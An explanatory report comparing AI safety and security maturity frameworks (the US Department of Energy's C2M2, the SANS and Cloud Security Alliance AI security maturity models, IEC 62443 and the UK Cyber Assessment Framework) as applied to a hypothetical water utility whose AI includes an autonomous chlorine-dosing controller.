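# AI safety and security maturity frameworks for critical infrastructure operators

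## What a maturity framework measures, and why physical systems are harder

A maturity framework, or maturity model, describes an organisation's practices at successive levels, from improvised to well managed, so that the organisation can identify its level and plan its next step. The format began with software contractors in the 1980s and later spread to cybersecurity. Since 2025 several bodies have written maturity models for artificial intelligence (AI), and operators of critical infrastructure have started to ask for similar models. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as power, water and transport.

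At H2OSecCon 2026, a security conference for the water sector, a utility asked where to find credible resources on AI safety and security. WaterISAC, through which US water utilities share warnings and advice, replied on 4 June in a notice titled *New SANS Framework Helps Organizations Assess AI Security Readiness* (2026). Its analyst recommended the AI Security Maturity Model from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, and wrote that it "directly addresses that need". The analyst also wrote that utilities are exploring AI tools for cybersecurity operations, customer service, data analysis and business processes, none of which involves controlling physical equipment.

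A second notice, WaterISAC's *AI Risk Management Frameworks Offer Practical Starting Points for Water Utilities* (2026), followed two weeks later. It advises utilities to begin by listing the AI they already use: staff chatbots, AI features in vendors' products, security software, customer service tools, document automation, and engineering or coding assistance. The advice is sensible, and the sector already knows the format, since the American Water Works Association's (AWWA) *Water Sector Cybersecurity Risk Management Guidance* contains a maturity model for cybersecurity. But nearly everything on the list runs in an office, so the advice is incomplete for a utility whose AI changes what goes into the water.

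A hypothetical utility treats river water for a mid-sized city and uses AI in three places. Use A is an office assistant, a language model that drafts letters and helps staff answer customers. Use B predicts which pumps will fail from their vibration and temperature, and an engineer decides whether to send a crew. Use C sets the chlorine dose. Every five minutes, it reads the river's temperature and cloudiness, the flow through the plant and the chlorine level in the treated water, then changes the dose without human approval. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much can make people ill. WaterISAC's list covers use A well, use B in part and use C hardly at all.

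### Levels, scores and evidence

Today's maturity models descend from the Capability Maturity Model for Software. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on it in November 1986, after a request for a way for the US government to assess its software contractors. Projects often ran very late and cost twice their budget. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) attributes this more to poor management than to poor tools. When an undisciplined organisation did produce excellent work, it relied on "the heroic efforts of a dedicated team" and could not count on repeating the result once those people had left.

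The idea of stages came from quality management. Philip Crosby's *Quality Is Free* (1979) contains a grid of five stages through which companies adopt quality practices. Ron Radice and colleagues at IBM, working under Watts Humphrey, adapted the grid to software. Humphrey took their version to the SEI in 1986 and added the maturity levels.

There are five levels. At level 1, Initial, success depends on individuals, though the organisation may well ship software that works. At level 2, Repeatable, the organisation tracks cost and schedule well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects. At level 3, Defined, every project uses a tailored version of a documented standard process. At level 4, Managed, the organisation measures its process and products and keeps both within numerical limits. At level 5, Optimizing, it uses those measurements to keep improving. Each level builds on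 the one below. Paulk and colleagues warned that moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and that later moves usually took about two years each.

For use C, level 1 might be a single engineer who knows how the dosing model usually behaves and checks it informally. Level 3 would be a written procedure that every shift follows. At level 4, the utility would record the difference between the AI's dose and the dose the old rule would have given, and act when that difference exceeded a set limit.

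The scale is ordinal, so it ranks the levels but does not measure the distances between them. Level 4 ranks above level 2, but it is not twice as good, and an average of several levels has no clear meaning. Paulk and colleagues also distinguished capability, the range of results an organisation can expect from its process, from performance, the results it actually gets. They wrote that a radical change of technology can pull performance below capability while staff are still learning. Installing a first AI controller is such a change, so a utility's good score on older equipment is weak evidence about the new system.

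In some frameworks the organisation scores itself, with or without an outside facilitator, and in others an independent assessor does. Either way, the score should rest on evidence that staff carry out a practice, such as a document, log, configuration or test result. For example, four dated and signed reviews from the past year are evidence that operators review the chlorine limits every quarter, while a policy stating that they do is only a claim. The SEI ran into a version of this problem with a short questionnaire it released in 1987 as a simple tool for finding weak spots. Paulk and colleagues regretted that people too often mistook the questionnaire for the model.

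More maturity models have appeared since. *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)*, by the security vendor Cycode (2026), lists five independent AI maturity models released between August 2025 and June 2026. The organisation that now maintains CMMI, the SEI model's direct successor, added another in July 2026 for governance, risk, compliance and security teams, according to Salivio's *CMMI launches AI maturity model for governance teams* (2026).

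### Other documents on the same shelf

Operators also encounter several other kinds of document called "frameworks", and a utility that uses the wrong kind will not learn what it wanted to know.

A control catalogue is a list of specific technical and organisational safeguards, called controls, that an assessor can check. One example of a control is a rule that nobody logs in to the treatment works from outside without a second proof of identity. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, publishes a large catalogue of controls. Its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) adapts them to industrial equipment and notes where a control may not suit a plant. The utility can use a catalogue to learn which safeguards exist, but not how reliably its own staff apply them.

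A risk management framework is a procedure for reaching decisions. WaterISAC thought NIST's AI Risk Management Framework might be the most accessible first step for utilities. It has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). A utility that works through them should end up with named owners, a list of AI uses and a view of the possible harms, but it does not receive a maturity level. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard that sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them. WaterISAC suggested it for utilities that want a formal system and can spare the staff.

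Other scales grade a single system. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued in 2023 has one that runs from level 0, where a plant uses no AI, to level 4, where an algorithm operates the plant with no human intervention. A higher level means the system is more autonomous and may bring more scrutiny from the regulator, but it doesn't mean the operator manages AI well. A plant could be at level 4 on this scale and only level 1 on a maturity model, which is the combination to worry about.

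The frameworks that matter most to an operator grade its own safeguards, but some maturity models measure how far an organisation has got in adopting AI, and safeguards are only a part of that. The model in "A Path to Successful AI Adoption", by the non-profit research organisation MITRE (2023), has six pillars, one of which concerns ethical and responsible use. MITRE divides the pillars into 20 dimensions and asks one multiple-choice question about each. On 8 June 2026 the SEI released an AI Adoption Maturity Model, built with the consultancy Accenture. Its stated aim is to help organisations move past experiments and scale AI with measurable results (Accenture, 2026). According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*, the team surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and reviewed more than 100 earlier AI maturity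 efforts. "Risk and governance" is one of the model's eight dimensions. A utility that prudently keeps AI away from its chlorine dosing could score lower on such a model than one that does not. Indexes that grade AI developers are even less relevant to an operator, because they assess the company that trained a model and not how a water utility uses it.

### How a plant controls itself

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, as distinct from office IT. Most of it consists of control loops. In each loop, a sensor measures the process, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the set point, and an actuator such as a valve, breaker or motor changes the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeatedly runs stored instructions for logic, timing and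 arithmetic while the plant is operating.

Before the invented utility adopted AI, a sensor measured the chlorine left in the treated water, and a PLC compared the reading with a set point of, say, 0.8 milligrams per litre. If the reading fell to 0.6, the PLC sped up the dosing pump, then slowed it as the reading recovered. This is closed-loop control, in which the result of each action feeds into the next. In an open loop, the pump would run at a fixed rate regardless of the reading, and in manual mode a person would set the rate. NIST notes that loops can also be nested, with one supplying the set point for another, and that their cycles last from milliseconds to minutes.

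Some plants have a further layer, the safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers often keep it independent of the ordinary controls so that a fault in those controls cannot disable it. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants typically have such systems. A water utility may have something simpler, such as a switch that turns off the dosing pump when chlorine passes a limit.

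Engineers use the Purdue model to describe a device's position in a plant's network. The model arranges the plant's equipment and networks in levels from 0 to 5, which are unrelated to maturity.

| Purdue level | What sits there | At the example utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | The PLC that drives the dosing pump |
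| 2, local supervision | Control software and operators' screens for one process | The treatment screen; use C runs here and sends its doses down to level 1 |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Systems that watch the whole site and store its data | The archive of pump readings, and use B |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Office IT | Billing, email and use A |

Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and language models to levels 4 and 5, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies. The invented utility follows that pattern.

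### Advice, control and the person in between

Automation follows fixed rules written in advance, while autonomy means responding to situations that nobody programmed in advance, with little or no human approval. A chlorine loop that has run unattended for twenty years is therefore automatic but not autonomous. The NRC distinguishes the two by where the rule came from. A reactor protection system trips when a measurement exceeds a defined limit, whereas training an algorithm on data determines both when an autonomous system acts and what it does. By autumn 2026 the NRC was using "super intelligence", or SI, on its website for the same technology that its plan calls AI.

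Many AI systems have no autonomy. Use B is advisory AI, which means a person reads its output and decides whether to act on it. Use C is an AI controller, because its output changes a physical process directly. A human-in-the-loop system falls between the two, since a person must approve each action before it takes effect. The utility could convert use C to this arrangement, but at one decision every five minutes, its operators would face 288 approvals a day and would probably stop giving each one much thought. On faster processes, such as balancing a power grid, there may be no time for human approval.

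The utility can provide a fallback, the conventional automation or manual operation that the process returns to when the AI fails or leaves its safe range. For use C, this would be the old PLC loop with its set point of 0.8. The fallback needs regular testing and operators who still know how to run the plant without the AI.

The need for a fallback is one reason practices that score well in an office do not carry over to a plant. If use A goes wrong, the utility can switch it off at once, and some letters will be late. Switching off use C without a working fallback leaves the chlorine in the city's water uncontrolled. NIST says that, in OT in general, operators must often schedule outages days or weeks ahead, rebooting a component is usually no remedy, and any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable. A level description that rewards quick patching and quick shutdown would be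 right for use A but could be dangerous for use C.

Evidence is also harder to get. The utility can test its office assistant with thousands of questions in an afternoon, but it cannot send badly dosed water to the city to test use C. The flood conditions that would test the model most may occur only a few times a year. In June 2024 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop with government, researchers and five infrastructure sectors, including water. In their report on the workshop, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) wrote that thorough testing can be prohibitively expensive, or even technically impossible, where an AI application controls physical systems. Simulation helps to the extent that the simulator resembles the plant.

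They also noticed that heavily regulated operators are used to requirements that they either meet or fail, while an AI model gives a certain output only with some probability. "The controller keeps chlorine within limits" is a yes-or-no statement for a simple hard-wired cut-off, but for use C it needs a percentage and the conditions under which somebody measured it, which few checklists have room for.

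### Three things called safety

The utility at H2OSecCon asked about AI safety and security together, but the model WaterISAC recommended has only "security" in its title. Security means keeping systems and information confidential, intact and available, especially against people trying to interfere with them. A perfectly secure system can still be unsafe. If the chlorine sensor fouls and reads low, use C may overdose the water without any intruder being involved. Crichton and colleagues found that the boundary between safety and security confused operators, who were often unsure how to apply NIST's AI framework alongside its cybersecurity framework.

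"Safety" is ambiguous. Plant engineers use it to mean functional safety, which is the protection of people, property and the environment from harm caused by a malfunctioning control or protection system. The overdose is a failure of this kind. People who work with language models more often mean that a model's output should not be harmful or false. Use A fails in this sense if it drafts a reply telling a customer that the tap water is fine to drink during a boil-water notice, which could make someone ill even though every pump and valve worked as designed.

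A third group, mostly AI developers and the people who study or regulate them, uses the word for the safety of frontier models. They are concerned with whether the most capable systems could cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. A utility has little influence over this but can still be affected, for instance when an advanced model makes it easier to find flaws in the software that runs the utility's pumps, a development WaterISAC raised in its second notice.

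A framework can deal thoroughly with one of these meanings and omit the others. Suppose the utility scores itself against a maturity model written for office AI. The utility keeps an inventory of its AI, limits who may change a model, logs inputs and outputs, and filters harmful text. Use C can pass every item that applies to it even if nobody has asked how far the dose may move in five minutes, or what happens when the sensor fouls. In their joint guidance on OT, CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" on its own only for functional safety, and expressly exclude bias, fairness and the generation of harmful content. Conversely, then, a utility that relied on that guidance alone might protect its chlorine dosing well but never check what its office assistant tells customers about the water.

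## The US Department of Energy's cybersecurity maturity model (C2M2)

Many energy operators already use the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), which the US Department of Energy developed with the energy industry in 2012. US energy companies have used it since then to evaluate their cybersecurity and prioritise spending on it. The model is free, and organisations in any sector can use it. The Department of Energy (2022) released the current version, 2.1, in June 2022. This version covers both OT and office IT. A utility that wanted to assess its AI without learning a new framework might reasonably start with C2M2.

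C2M2 consists of 356 practices, each a short statement of something an organisation does, such as "Changes to assets are documented, at least in an ad hoc manner". The practices fall into 10 domains: assets and changes to them, threats and vulnerabilities, risk, access, situational awareness (mostly logging and monitoring), incident response and continuity, third parties, workforce, architecture, and the cybersecurity programme as a whole. Within a domain, each practice belongs to one of three maturity indicator levels, MIL1 to MIL3. An organisation that has not completed MIL1 is at MIL0.

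As the level rises, the work becomes more thorough and more firmly established. At MIL1, for example, an operator needs only some kind of list of the equipment its service depends on. At MIL2 the list also includes equipment that an attacker could exploit, and at MIL3 it is complete and up to date. MIL1 also allows a practice to depend on the initiative of one person or team, much like the lowest level of the SEI's software model. MIL2 requires written procedures and adequate resources, and MIL3 adds policies, named people with the right skills, and some tracking of whether the work is effective.

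### How a domain gets its level

The Department of Energy's *Version 2.1 Self-Evaluation Cheat Sheet* defines four possible answers, and a group of staff chooses one for each practice. "Fully implemented" means the organisation performs the practice as written. "Largely implemented" means the practice is complete but has a recognised opportunity for improvement. "Partially implemented" means the practice is incomplete, and "not implemented" means the organisation does not perform it.

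The first two answers count as a pass and the other two as a fail. To reach a level in a domain, an organisation must pass every practice at that level and every level below it. The rule applies to each domain separately, so an evaluation produces ten results and no overall grade. For example, an operator could be at MIL3 for access and MIL1 for third parties.

Suppose the example water utility evaluates its treatment works against the asset domain's 36 practices and passes all but ASSET-4f, which concerns the ability to reverse changes to important assets. Staff can restore the old program on any PLC, but nobody has kept earlier versions of the dosing model behind use C, so they answer "partially implemented".

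| Level | Practices in the asset domain | Practices the utility passes |
|---|---|---|
| MIL1 | 5 | 5 |
| MIL2 | 18 | 17 |
| MIL3 | 13 | 13 |

The utility is at MIL1, and its 13 passes at MIL3 can't raise its level until it fixes its one failure at MIL2. A neighbouring utility that passes all 23 practices at MIL1 and MIL2, and none above, is at MIL2 with 12 fewer passes. A third utility that passes only the five MIL1 practices is at MIL1, the same level as the first. If the first utility's one failure had been at MIL1, for example because nobody recorded changes to the dosing model, it would be at MIL0.

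The all-or-nothing rule is useful because it prompts someone to look for the missing versions, which an average would hide among 35 good answers. But the level is a poor summary, since MIL1 in this domain can mean anything from 5 passes to 35. The self-evaluation tool's report also lists the answer to every practice, and a manager should read those answers before the level. In the sample results in the Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self-Evaluation Guide*, two domains are at MIL0 because staff had only partially implemented some MIL1 practices.

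The line between passing and failing a practice falls between "largely" and "partially" implemented. The Department suggests that the group count the actions still needed to fully implement the practice. If only one remains, or if the remaining actions are minor, the practice is largely implemented. If several remain, the group may choose either answer, depending on the number. The utility still needs to archive the old versions of its dosing model and rehearse restoring one. A group that considered two actions a small number could answer "largely implemented", which would raise the asset domain from MIL1 to MIL3 without any change at the plant.

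A weakness in one domain can also affect others, because some practices depend on practices elsewhere in the model. One situational awareness practice requires predefined states of operation, which are agreed modes that the organisation switches to when conditions change. Practices in four other domains (threats, incident response, workforce and architecture) rely on those states. If the utility has not defined them, it should not pass the practices that rely on them either.

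### Eight hours in a room

Staff usually settle the answers in a workshop. The Department of Energy recommends spending at least eight hours on it over one or two days, or holding a series of online sessions of 60 to 90 minutes each. A senior sponsor supports the exercise, a facilitator leads it without influencing the answers, and a scribe records the reasons for them. The leaders of cybersecurity, IT and OT take part in every domain, and people from procurement, legal, human resources and other departments join for the domains relevant to their work. The Department's list of suggested participants includes nobody who builds or maintains AI, so the utility would have to remember to invite the person who looks after its dosing model.

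The group answers by consensus, which here means that everyone has been heard and can support the answer, even if some disagree with it. The group gives credit only for what the organisation is doing as of the day of the workshop, not for plans for next year or a disaster recovery plan too old to use. For use C, the utility therefore gets no credit for a fallback test that it has scheduled but not yet carried out.

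An eight-hour workshop covering 356 practices leaves about 80 seconds for each, including discussion. Experienced staff can say what they do in that time, but they can hardly prove it. Policies and procedures are among the inputs to an evaluation, but the workshop has no step in which somebody examines a log, a configuration or a test result. The Department of Energy notes that organisations can adapt C2M2 for a more rigorous exercise. They could do so with little effort by using the tool's notes field to record the document or record that supports each passing answer, and following up later where the field is empty.

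Before the workshop, the organisation must also choose what to evaluate, which C2M2 calls the function. This can be a whole company, a department, a single plant or a group of systems. The choice determines whether the evaluation covers AI at all. If the water utility evaluates only its billing department, the group will discuss use A but not chlorine. If it evaluates everything at once, the group may have to settle on a compromise that accurately describes neither a well-run office nor a neglected treatment works. The Department of Energy therefore recommends the smallest number of separate evaluations that still gives an accurate picture. It offers several ways to combine the results, including taking the lowest level in each domain or an average, but warns that a combined score can mislead. Because the levels are only a ranking, using the lowest is easier to defend than using an average.

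### Targets, and scores that nobody collects

An operator sets a target level for each of the ten domains, and these targets make up its target profile. It is not supposed to aim for MIL3 in every domain. First-time users usually set their targets after they have seen their results. The water utility might want MIL3 for incident response at the treatment works, MIL2 for assets and MIL1 for workforce, and then spend its money on the largest gaps between those targets and its results. According to the Department, organisations often set their targets too high because they believe only the top level is effective, and they pay more than the improvement is worth. The Department designed MIL1 so that companies of any size could reach it. An organisation can also set targets for individual practices, which suits the utility's problem with old versions of its dosing model better than a new target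 level for the whole domain.

An operator's results stay with the operator. The Department of Energy's online tool processes and stores all answers on the user's own computer and sends nothing back to the web server. Users set privacy as a condition while the first version was being developed. Department staff will facilitate a free evaluation for US energy companies, but the Department promises on its *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2)* page that it "never collects or shares any self-evaluation data" from these sessions.

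The Department's policy of not collecting results probably makes the answers more honest. A list of a utility's unprotected systems would be valuable to an attacker, and staff might be tempted to improve their answers if they knew a regulator would read them. C2M2 is also explicitly not for regulatory use. But the policy means that the Department has no national average and can't tell a utility whether MIL1 for third parties is normal for its size. It can report more than 3,500 requests for the PDF version of the tool, but these indicate interest rather than completed evaluations. Operators can compare themselves with each other only if a group of them agrees to pool anonymous results, and even then they would need to have chosen similar functions and interpreted "largely implemented" in a similar way. An operator's most reliable comparison is with its own results from a year earlier, using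 the same scope and preferably the same facilitator. Without pooled scores, it is also hard for researchers to find out whether operators at higher levels suffer fewer incidents.

### What version 2.1 contains on AI

The Department has twice presented C2M2 as up to date on AI. When it released version 2.0 in July 2021, the Department of Energy (2021) wrote that it better addressed technologies such as cloud, mobile and artificial intelligence. A year later Muneer (2022), in *Department of Energy Releases Version 2.1 Update of the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity*, repeated the point and added quantum computing to the list. For the update, 145 experts from 77 organisations revised two-thirds of the practices, carried out 12 reviews of how C2M2 dealt with emerging threats, and tested the model at nine companies.

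There is little sign of AI in the practices themselves. No practice in the asset, threat, risk or access domains mentions it. The Department of Energy's guide groups the practices in the remaining domains by subject, and the subjects include supplier selection, network protection, data backups and staff training, but not AI. The main changes Muneer lists are a new architecture domain, a substantially revised risk domain and a broader treatment of suppliers. So the claim that the update addressed AI probably means that the practices are general enough to cover it. The Department wrote them in abstract terms so that very different organisations could use them.

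Version 2.1 also has help text that facilitators use to explain each practice. The help text cannot make up for a missing practice, because an organisation's level depends only on its answers to the practices. It also dates from June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so any advice it contains on AI predates the language models now used in most offices.

In November 2026 the Department of Energy still listed version 2.1 as the latest version of C2M2. The newest supporting material was a July 2026 guide to drawing up a list of likely threats, and the Department had not finished matching the model's practices to version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The Department is working on AI in a separate research programme, described on its page *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. One of the programme's three pillars is to harden the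 AI that operates, controls or defends US energy systems. Its partners are national laboratories, utilities and universities, and it produces tools and methods, so for now operators cannot use it to score themselves.

### Bringing AI in through the existing domains

Operators can already apply the current version of C2M2 to any AI system, because its definition of an asset includes software, cloud services and systems that a third party manages. C2M2 separately lists information assets, which include set points, configuration files and the historical data that plants store. For use B, the utility would therefore list the prediction software as one asset and the years of pump readings that trained it as another. It would record the version and owner of each, and treat retraining as a change that somebody has to approve. AI that keeps learning while it operates changes without anybody requesting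 it, so the utility could switch off learning between approved updates, or limit how far the system may drift before a person reviews it.

The third-party domain covers how an organisation chooses suppliers and products and what security it requires of them. With AI, most of the useful questions are about what happens after purchase. A supplier may retrain or replace a model, or change what data it keeps, and the buyer may notice only a change in output. The utility could require notice of each new version of the language model behind use A, a period in which it can refuse the change, and a clear answer on whether the supplier trains on customers' letters.

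In the architecture domain, the relevant practices concern network segmentation, secure software development and data security. In applying them, the utility would check whether use B can only read pump data or can also send commands to the plant. If it only needs to read, a one-way connection removes a route that an attacker could take from the prediction software to the pumps. The access domain also helps, because it treats services and devices as having their own identities, with only the privileges they need.

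Incident response is the domain that fits AI least well. An operator can extend its continuity plans, backups and exercises to AI. If use B fails, engineers go back to inspecting pumps on a fixed schedule, and the continuity plan should contain that schedule. But the operator first has to recognise an incident. Staff know what to do when ransomware locks a screen, but no alarm sounds when a prediction model has slowly become less accurate since the utility replaced its pumps. The utility would have to add its own criteria for declaring an incident, such as a number of missed failures per month.

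Counting AI systems among its assets is not difficult, but the operator has to do it itself. Two utilities could both report MIL2 for assets even if only one had thought to count its AI systems, and their scores would not show the difference. An operator that uses C2M2 for AI should attach a list of its AI systems to the result.

### IEC 62443 and the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework

Plants outside the US energy sector often work with IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. It has two scales that are easy to confuse. The security levels describe the strength of protection, from protection against accidental violations at level 1 to protection against state-sponsored attackers at level 4 (Niedermaier, 2026, *OT Security Maturity Models*). The maturity levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe how an organisation works, as initial, managed,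 defined or improving. They derive from CMMI, the successor to the SEI model, and apply to companies that develop control products, those that install and maintain them and, since a 2024 revision, plant owners.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is the most useful for a buyer of AI. At level 2, a supplier has a written process that it may not yet have used, while at level 3 it can show that its staff follow the process repeatedly. C2M2 calls for an organisation to follow its written procedures from MIL2 onwards, but relies on workshop participants to report whether it does. The water utility could ask the vendor of its dosing model for a level 3 development process. This would show that the vendor handles security flaws consistently, but not whether the model doses chlorine correctly.

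The UK National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework uses 14 principles, each divided into outcomes, instead of a ladder of maturity levels. For each outcome, it describes what an assessor would expect to see if an operator had achieved it, had not achieved it or, in many cases, had partly achieved it. An operator fails an outcome if even one statement on the "not achieved" list is true, which makes the framework about as strict as C2M2 on a smaller scale. The larger difference is that UK regulators see the results. They use the framework to oversee operators of essential services and can set the profile that an operator has to meet, so they can compare operators in a way that the US Department of Energy cannot.

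It also goes further than C2M2 on AI. The centre published version 4.0 in August 2025 and said it had improved the coverage of AI-related cyber risks throughout. This prompts British operators to consider AI, which American operators using C2M2 have to think of themselves. The framework is still about cyber risk, so a British waterworks with its own version of use C would need something else to assess the dosing.

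### Use C in a C2M2 workshop

If the water utility chooses its treatment works as the function, use C is clearly within scope. A facilitator could turn some of the practices directly into questions for the group.

| Question about use C | C2M2 practice | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the list of important equipment and software include the dosing controller? | ASSET-1a | MIL1 |
| Does the list of important information include its set points and dose limits? | ASSET-2a | MIL1 |
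| Does somebody approve each change, including each retraining, before it takes effect? | ASSET-4a | MIL1 |
| Does the controller keep a log of its activity? | SITUATION-1a | MIL1 |
| Can staff restore the previous version of the dosing model? | ASSET-4f | MIL2 |
| Does the controller have only the access it needs to do its job? | ACCESS-2d | MIL2 |
| Does somebody consider the effect on dosing before installing a security patch? | THREAT-1h | MIL2 |
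| Has anyone independent of the treatment works looked for weaknesses in it? | THREAT-1k | MIL3 |

A utility that had never asked these questions would be safer for asking them. The question about patches suits a plant particularly well. Under the continuity practices, the utility would also write the fallback into its continuity plan and test it in an exercise with the AI switched off.

C2M2 has limited coverage of failures that don't involve an attacker. The Department of Energy restricts it to cybersecurity practices, and defines cyber risk as possible harm from unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. The model treats safety mostly as something an attacker might take away, and lists "loss of safety" as an example of a hostile party's aims. A chlorine overdose therefore falls within C2M2 if an intruder altered the sensor's reading, but outside it if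 the sensor was merely fouled. Logging and monitoring might still help operators notice the fouled sensor, since the situational awareness domain covers the state of the plant as well as its security.

ASSET-4d, a MIL2 practice, requires an organisation to test changes to its higher-priority assets before deploying them, but does not specify what the test should show. The utility could answer "fully implemented" after confirming that a retrained dosing model starts up and communicates with the PLC, without checking what dose it would choose when the river floods.

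## The SANS and Cloud Security Alliance AI security maturity models

Operators that find too little about AI in C2M2 can use a maturity model devoted to it. SANS and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association that writes security guidance for cloud computing, each released one in May 2026, and both named it the AI Security Maturity Model. SANS published on 11 May and CSA on 19 May. WaterISAC recommended the SANS model to water utilities. Because the models share a name, a manager who hears that a neighbouring utility has reached level 3 needs to ask which one it used. SANS gives an operator one overall stage, while CSA gives it twelve separate levels. SANS also scores how well security staff use AI in their own work, which CSA deliberately leaves out.

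### Fifteen questions and one stage

The SANS model has three pillars. Protect covers the security of the AI systems an organisation runs. Utilize covers the security team's own use of AI, for example to spot intrusions. Govern covers policy, accountability, risk management and training. An organisation's overall rating is one of five stages: Unaware/Ad Hoc, Reactive/Policy-Emerging, Defined/Risk-Informed, Managed/Integrated and Optimizing/Adaptive.

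The *SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook* (Cochran, 2026) makes data classification a condition for leaving Stage 1, because an organisation can't write a useful AI policy until it knows where its sensitive data is. From Stage 3, it also requires a named human owner for every AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions itself, such as running other software, instead of only producing text.

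The score comes from an online questionnaire, SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). It has five questions for each pillar and takes about ten minutes, or 40 seconds a question, which is half the time a C2M2 workshop allows for each practice. The user scores each answer from 0 to 5 using short descriptions. On the question about an inventory of AI systems, an organisation with no list scores 0 or 1. A list that covers only approved tools and has known gaps scores 2. A complete list, with an owner and an approved use for every system, scores 3. A 4 also requires the organisation to measure how complete the list is, and a 5 requires software that continuously looks for new AI systems. The example water utility would score 2 if its list included the office assistant and the pump predictions but not the dosing model, which came with the treatment equipment and never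 went through the IT department.

Most of the scales progress from informal effort to documented practice, then to measurement and automation. On four of the 15, the top level describes something closer to reputation. To score 5 on governance structure, an organisation needs outside recognition and influence over industry standards. The top descriptions for the security team's skills, vendor checks and workforce training mention attracting talent, shaping vendors' practices or mentoring other organisations. A city waterworks could manage its AI very well without ever scoring 5 on any of these four scales.

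SANS tells users to score themselves no higher than 2 on anything they can describe but cannot support with a document, policy or metric. In its launch announcement, SANS Institute (2026) argued that a 30-person company at a genuine Stage 2 is better off than an enterprise that claims Stage 3 without documentation. C2M2 has no such cap, but adding one to any self-assessment is sensible. If the utility's operators all know how to return to the old chlorine loop but nobody has recorded a test of it, the utility would score at most 2 for that capability.

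The questionnaire instructs users to apply the ceiling to themselves, although Cochran describes it as automatic. A written policy is enough to lift the ceiling, even if nobody follows the policy.

### The weights and the two caps

The questionnaire combines the three pillar scores into a weighted average. By default, Protect and Govern count for 35% each and Utilize for 30%. The weights change with the user's industry. Govern counts for 40% in the government and defence profile and 45% in the education and research profile.

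Suppose a contractor has secured the example utility's AI superbly, but the utility has no AI policy and nobody is accountable for its AI. It scores 5 for Protect, 4 for Utilize and 1 for Govern:

0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.35 × 1 = 3.30

This would put the utility at Stage 3, but two SANS rules each limit it to Stage 2. The Governance Floor Rule caps the overall stage at one above the Govern stage, and the Minimum Pillar Rule caps it at one above the lowest pillar score. Changing the industry profile would not change the result, since the weighted score stays above 2 even when Govern counts for 45%.

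SANS introduced the caps so that a high score on one pillar could not mask a serious weakness in another. The caps matter only when pillar scores differ by more than one point, because otherwise the average is at most one point above the lowest score. A few more sets of scores show their effect on organisations with uneven scores.

| Protect, Utilize, Govern | Weighted score | Highest stage the caps allow | Overall stage |
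|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 1 | 3.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 4, 1, 4 | 3.10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 1, 3 | 2.40 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, 0, 3 | 2.10 | 1 | 1 |

SANS could delete the Governance Floor Rule without changing any organisation's result, provided the questionnaire rounds scores consistently. The other rule already limits an organisation to one stage above its lowest pillar. Govern is itself a pillar, so the lowest pillar score can never be higher than the Govern score. An organisation that follows that rule is therefore also no more than one stage above Govern.

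The redundancy matters because SANS presents governance as special, although Protect and Utilize limit the overall stage in the same way. Cochran, in *Download the SANS AI Security Maturity Model eBook*, writes that "Governance sets the ceiling on your entire AI security program". The utility in the table's second row has good protection and governance, but its security team makes little use of AI, so it has the same overall stage as the one with hardly any governance.

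This is a poor result for an operator with reasons to keep AI out of its security work. Suppose the utility scores 3 on the two questions about whether its security staff understand AI and check vendors' claims, but 0 on the other three because they don't use AI to detect, investigate or hunt for attacks. If the pillar score is a plain average, the utility gets 1.2 for Utilize and can't rise above Stage 2, however well it protects and governs its AI.

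In its advice on AI for industrial control systems, SANS Institute recommends against blocking suspicious traffic by default, with or without AI, because false alarms commonly disrupt safety and engineering work. The questionnaire, however, awards a 4 for AI-supported response when a system acts by itself in validated scenarios, and a 5 when AI agents may carry out basic repairs. A utility can follow the industrial advice at its treatment works and automate responses only on its office network, but it should then answer the question separately for each.

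A smaller problem affects the bottom two rows of the table, because SANS gives scores of 0 and 1 the same description on every question. If the security team's answers all fall into this lowest band, the choice between 0 and 1 is arbitrary. But a Utilize score of 0 caps the whole organisation at Stage 1, while a score of 1 allows Stage 2.

For the SANS model, Cochran recommends Stage 2 for organisations that use only basic AI features in purchased software, Stage 3 or above for most that process regulated data or run customer-facing AI, and Stage 5, the highest, for those that want AI security to set them apart from competitors. These examples concern information and customers, so at the example utility they apply more obviously to the office assistant than to the dosing model. A utility that relied on them alone could easily set its target too low.

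### Twelve levels and no total

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) is for security managers whose colleagues have already adopted AI and who have to decide what to change. It applies to an organisation's whole AI security programme and does not determine whether any one AI project is secure. It assumes that the organisation already has an ordinary security programme, such as one built on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A utility still struggling with passwords and backups should start with C2M2.

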